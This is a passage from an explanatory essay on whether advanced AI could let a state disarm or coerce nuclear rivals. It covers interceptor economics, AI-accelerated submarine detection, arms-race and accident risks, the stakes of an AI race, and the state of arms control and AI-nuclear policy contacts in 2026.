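| Price of one interceptor | Cost to stop a $1 million missile without decoys | Cost to stop it with nine convincing decoys |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
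| $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

Pimpale's example therefore requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. The same article forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. Even after a hundredfold fall, adding nine good decoys to each missile would make the two sides' costs equal again, provided that the decoys cost little compared with the missile.

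The evidence for such large savings is also incomplete. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. Both are largely office work that AI might take over. The remaining 31 to 51% is the direct cost of what the companies sell, including materials and physical labour. Even if AI made research and development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only by a factor of about two to three.

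For larger savings, AI would also have to make the materials and components cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, because their prices include a lot of engineering work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment also costs more because of paperwork and security-cleared staff, and AI might reduce those costs too. So a tenfold saving is plausible for some products, but the companies' accounts don't show that it would apply to interceptors.

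Pimpale estimates that once the leader's AI lead was large enough, it would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. The rival would develop countermeasures during that time, but the leader could improve its systems faster. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit this advantage, because even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for their results. If experiments took up a fifth of a project's time and AI couldn't shorten them, the project could never go more than five times as fast.

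Lalwani and Winter-Levy's best reply is that many countermeasures are cheap. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state does not need equally advanced technology to use them. Pimpale agrees that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. The cost argument is therefore stronger when a rival needs expensive hardware, such as new submarines, than when it can use netting.

But netting would help little against the attack Pimpale considers most feasible, a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the rival's forces are at known locations and only a few of its submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. The rival would have to keep more of its launchers and submarines on patrol all the time. It would probably have a few years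 to prepare, since tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide, but the extra patrols would be expensive to sustain. Pimpale makes a good case that AI could make a reliable deterrent more expensive, but a weaker case that a determined rival could not afford one.

### A century of sensor research in ten years

Submarines are harder to adapt than launchers because a navy plans and builds them over decades. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

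The scenario also shows what Stefanick's 20-year forecast for submarines depends on. At ten times the speed, 20 years of research would take two.

Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure as an illustration, not a prediction, but they describe one way AI might contribute. Superconductors can detect the small magnetic disturbances that a metal hull causes, but they need extreme cooling, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

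Faster research wouldn't guarantee a working sensor, because a century of progress might confirm that some signals are too weak to detect at useful distances. A state would also have to turn any discovery into thousands of devices in the water. Research that made submarines easier to find might also help engineers make them quieter. Still, a navy can't replace a fleet of submarines as quickly as an army can put up netting, so if AI did produce a much better sensor, submarines could stay vulnerable for a long time.

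### The cryptography disclosure

A recent case outside the nuclear field shows attack and adaptation advancing together. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, and nothing published links the weaknesses to nuclear systems, so the case is not evidence that AI can defeat nuclear command and control.

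It does show that adapting can depend heavily on earlier preparation. A replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already existed. It relies on mathematics chosen to resist future quantum computers, and according to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for it. Anthropic and OpenAI's move to those standards had been several years away, but they now plan to make it in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

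In July, after an earlier finding, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the switch to new algorithms was already under way (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). The exception would be if AI learned to break the new algorithms too.

Defenders also learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them to the US government. A state that wanted to exploit such a discovery would have kept it secret, so its rivals would have had no new reason to speed up their defensive work. Even the two companies, which knew exactly what they had found, expect to need months to protect their own systems.

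### The price of keeping up

A nuclear-armed state that adapts in time may still make the world more dangerous. Winter-Levy described the cycle of moves and countermoves as "essentially a form of nuclear arms racing". States that feel less secure build more warheads, launchers and decoys, which makes their rivals more suspicious.

Some countermeasures also make accidents more likely. A heavy vehicle carrying a nuclear missile is more likely to crash if it drives faster. If leaders worry that an enemy could intercept or block their orders, they may let officers in the field decide when to launch. They may also remove steps between a warning and a launch, which leaves less time to discover that the warning is false. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially concerned about states with fewer resources and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. In 2015, Long and Green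 knew of no evidence that Pakistan had delegated the authority to launch even its short-range nuclear weapons, despite pressures to do so.

A state might take these steps out of fear, before its rival had any new capability. Pimpale expects states that merely believed AI might weaken their deterrents to rely more on "launch on warning", which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike pre-emptively if it believes it has time to adapt. If it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, a preventive war looks more attractive.

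A sensible precaution could be dangerous in a crisis. Long and Green describe how a state that feared an American first strike might disperse its missiles. American surveillance would detect the movement, and some officials in Washington might then argue for attacking before the missiles were out of reach.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states' confidence in their second strike will affect how they use AI. A state that trusts its deterrent has little reason to put unreliable AI into its nuclear forces, while one that fears losing its deterrent may accept more risk for speed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States.

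In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had made a mistake and reported a malfunction. If a state trusted an AI warning system enough to remove such officers, nobody would be there to catch such an error. Even an officer who stayed on duty might trust the system too much to question it.

Horowitz does not think this outcome is inevitable. Armed forces want reliable weapons and don't like giving up control over them. AI that recognised a real launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. There is little evidence so far about how states will use AI in their nuclear forces. But Horowitz expects the risk to be highest soon after a technology appears, when people tend to trust it more than they should. In a fast takeoff, leaders might have to decide during that period whether to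 rely on a new tracking or warning system.

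## Would a lead in AI bring dominance, and what follows for the AI race?

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the US president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubted that the president would accept this without question. Even a president who did might not be sure enough to order a first strike, because nobody could have tested the system in a real attack. Winter-Levy added that the order would mean launching hundreds, potentially thousands, of nuclear weapons, trusting that nothing would go wrong.

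These doubts are strongest in peacetime, when the alternative to attacking is to carry on as before. In a crisis, a president who thought China was about to attack would have to weigh the risk of striking against the risk of waiting. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely even if AI improves the odds of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first, because better odds would add to the temptation to strike.

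### What history says about using an advantage

Winter-Levy's example of restraint is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, they thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. He thinks similar ethical and political norms might restrain a state with a large lead in AI.

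The monopoly also brought less influence than one might expect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, a year before its first nuclear test. But the comparison with AI is loose, because the early American arsenal was small and depended on bombers, so a quick victory was far from certain. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines a closer parallel, in which the United States has modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers, and speculates that American leaders would have been "dearly tempted" to strike. One democracy's restraint over four years is also weak evidence of how other governments would behave.

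Pimpale expects moral restraint to weaken as weapons improve. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried large warheads, and even a perfect strike would have killed tens of millions through fallout. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could destroy the same targets with much smaller warheads and little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that the death toll might then be in the tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars states have been willing to start. That figure assumes the attacker knows exactly where each target is. An attacker that had to bombard whole areas where launchers might be hidden would need far more explosive power and probably kill far more people.

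Winter-Levy's other examples are Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite overwhelming technological superiority. They show that a state far ahead in technology can fail to decide who governs another country, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could disarm a rival. In both wars, the United States was trying to keep a friendly government in power against an enemy that could hide and wait. A state that had destroyed China's nuclear weapons would not need to govern China. It could demand that China close its AI laboratories, for instance, and threaten to destroy a city if it refused.

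Afghanistan does support the narrower point that some threats are hard to make credible even when the other side can't retaliate. The Taliban had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector, so the United States could have destroyed Afghan cities without fear of nuclear retaliation. It did not do so, even to avoid defeat. But American survival was never at stake, and leaders might behave differently if they thought it was.

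These cases support Winter-Levy's complaint about the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", because a state that can disarm a rival may be unwilling to do so, and the rival may not obey even if it is disarmed.

Pimpale replies that the weapons may never need to be used. A state that could credibly threaten to win almost any war would have enormous leverage in negotiations. The president and Chinese leaders might both be unsure whether the AI system had found every weapon. Whether the Chinese leaders gave in would depend on which side was more willing to act despite its doubts.

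### How many surviving weapons are enough to deter?

AI is more likely to help a state destroy most of a rival's weapons than all of them. Nuclear strategists disagree about how useful that would be, and Winter-Levy described the dispute to 80,000 Hours.

Most academics follow the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, which holds that unless a state is very confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons, the number that survive hardly matters. If the United States destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. According to this theory, targeting a rival's second-strike forces is both pointless and dangerous.

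Damage limitation has long been US government policy and has some academic support. Its advocates see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. They also think a rival will take American threats to escalate more seriously if it believes the United States could limit the damage.

The interviewer, Rodriguez, found this persuasive. An attack with 300 nuclear weapons is extremely different from an attack with five, so a country that could reliably destroy 295 of 300 would face a very different decision from one that could destroy none.

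But even five may be too many. If they are missiles with ten warheads each, they could deliver 50 warheads. Suppose the attacker also has a missile defence with an 80% chance of stopping each missile before it releases its warheads. The chance of stopping all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The attacker would have greatly reduced its expected losses, but it would probably still suffer a nuclear strike.

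Better technology can't settle this disagreement. Winter-Levy called it a political question, because what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology. A government that would never risk a city to gain influence might risk one to avoid losing everything.

Whether a state would use its lead to attack also depends on how much its leaders care about their own people. One suggestion in the discussion that follows *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is that an authoritarian government might attack with a smaller lead than a democracy would need. If machines did most of the work, leaders would depend less on their citizens and might be more willing to put them at risk.

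Winter-Levy and Lalwani present the debate as open. 80,000 Hours' producers go further in their episode summary, writing that the geopolitical stakes would "remain unchanged" even if a state could destroy 95% of a rival's arsenal. China has roughly 600 warheads, so the surviving 5% would be 30, enough to destroy many cities but far fewer than the full arsenal could. If the argument for damage limitation is even partly right, AI could give a state more bargaining power without making a splendid first strike possible.

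### Pressure that avoids nuclear weapons

A state might also try to get its way without threatening its rival's nuclear forces. Rodriguez asked whether superintelligent AI could be used to coerce nuclear powers through economic, information or cyber operations. Winter-Levy said it was certainly possible that new forms of competition would get around nuclear weapons. But he described the record of such methods against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously", at least on issues those states care about.

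His main evidence is an economic comparison from the *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Lalwani. The US economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get North Korea to do what it wants. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the ratio would be almost 10,000 to one, but North Korea could still threaten the same cities.

Fearon likens this "balance of nerves" to an auction in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a poorer state can outbid a richer one that cares less about the outcome.

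North Korea is an imperfect test of this idea because it resisted American pressure for decades before it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, helped by Chinese support and by conventional weapons that could devastate Seoul. Its independence has also left it poor and isolated. If AI reduced Russia or China to a similar position, their leaders might reasonably feel dominated even though nobody could invade their countries.

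*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leading state might bring this about through small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to its rival. In the essay's example, the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. It uses its AI advantage to build overwhelming conventional forces, and spreads sophisticated propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. It also widens its lead by slowing China's industry and military research with attacks that China cannot confidently trace.

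The essay's precedent is the Soviet Union, which never lost a war to the United States but collapsed partly because of the economic strain of the arms race. Its nuclear weapons could not prevent the collapse. But Russia kept most of those weapons, and the United States has limited leverage over it today, so even the collapse of a nuclear rival did not give the United States lasting control.

Advancing in small steps is also risky, as the essay acknowledges, because nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response. A leader might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor. The risk also accumulates with each step. If each one had a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear response, the chance of at least one such response would be about 33% after 20 steps and 64% after 50. To avoid this, the leading state would need AI that could predict or manipulate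 its rival's decisions very well, but the rival's own AI advisers might help it resist.

The essay therefore reaches different conclusions for different countries. The United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its forces. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might keep its weapons while its economy and conventional forces became obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to dominate, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries. In the essay's view, nuclear weapons mainly give states time, which helps only those that can use it to develop their own AI.

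This objection is hard for Lalwani and Winter-Levy to answer because a critic can accept much of their case about nuclear forces and still raise it. They argue that a nuclear state can protect its most important interests by threatening to escalate. But a long series of minor losses could damage those interests without giving the state an obvious moment to make the threat. The weaker state could threaten to escalate over a minor loss, but that would make a nuclear crisis more likely.

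### What would the winner of an AI race gain?

Goldstein and Salib argued in March 2025, before the *Foreign Affairs* article, that the value of winning the AI race depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. The table shows their reasoning as it applies to a nuclear-armed state.

| | If deterrence holds | If deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|
| The state wins the race | It gains influence abroad but cannot safely invade a nuclear rival | It could dictate terms, but its rivals may take desperate risks to prevent this |
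| The state loses the race | It loses influence abroad but can still protect its own territory | It may have to accept the winner's terms |

If deterrence holds, winning the AI race is worth less than it would be if it brought total dominance, and losing is less disastrous. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. But it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so China's stronger conventional forces would probably prevail there. They also expect the leading state to fight more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposing sides without attacking each other directly.

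The survival of nuclear deterrence is much more reassuring for nuclear powers than for everyone else. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and it could lose its independence even if deterrence between the United States and China still worked. American allies would have good reason to care who won the race.

Fearon concludes that states have less reason to rush to build AGI or to attack a rival that might get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals' AI projects, but a state has less reason to do so if those projects can't threaten its nuclear deterrent. Fearon adds that if AI could do almost anything, a race would still not be justified, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

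States would still have an incentive to compete, because AI would bring large economic and conventional military advantages. A government might also want to win the race in case deterrence failed, even if it thought that unlikely. But protecting its own nuclear forces would insure against that more directly than trying to win, and would work against any rival that took the lead.

A government that exaggerates what AI will do for it could also provoke a conflict. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

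### Lalwani's recommendations and their progress

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that governments should be careful about saying they need to race to advanced AI, or be first to build a "wonder weapon", because this could encourage rivals to start a costly and dangerous nuclear competition. More careful language would help only if a state's actions matched it, since its rivals would also see any new satellites and interceptors.

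She also recommended several other steps, which she considers worthwhile whether AI advances quickly or slowly:

- Governments should hire more people who understand AI, and include them alongside nuclear experts when making policy.
- They should check nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace.
- They should keep communication channels with rivals open, pursue arms control talks and strengthen the ethical, political and legal limits on using nuclear weapons.

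The last of these depends on cooperation between rivals. Pimpale doubts that a state with a large AI lead would sign a treaty limiting it, because only the other side would benefit. But the leading state would also benefit if the treaty made a frightened rival less likely to launch missiles on a false alarm.

Arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

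On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. Xi did leave out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. But the next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for formal disarmament talks with the United States, with or without China, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

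Agreements specifically about AI may be easier to reach. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project in November 2026 to look for measures that China and the United States might both accept. Governments have been fairly willing to reject letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself, but they have not made formal commitments. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to keep humans in control in practice.

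Contact between AI and nuclear experts has grown since the interview, when Rodriguez had the impression that there was none. In July 2026, Jason Pruet of OpenAI joined nuclear specialists at a meeting in Rome for a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, brought the first participants in its AI and nuclear policy programme to the San Francisco Bay Area for five days (Mishra 2026, *On the Ground in Silicon Valley*).

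The institute is taking applications for a second group until 8 January 2027 (*Call for Applications*, 2026). After the Bay Area visit, Murphy still saw an urgent need for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to understand each other's fields (*Two Black Boxes*, 2026). The programme trains mid-career national security professionals, which could help governments find the expertise Lalwani wants, but officials would still have to include them in nuclear decisions.
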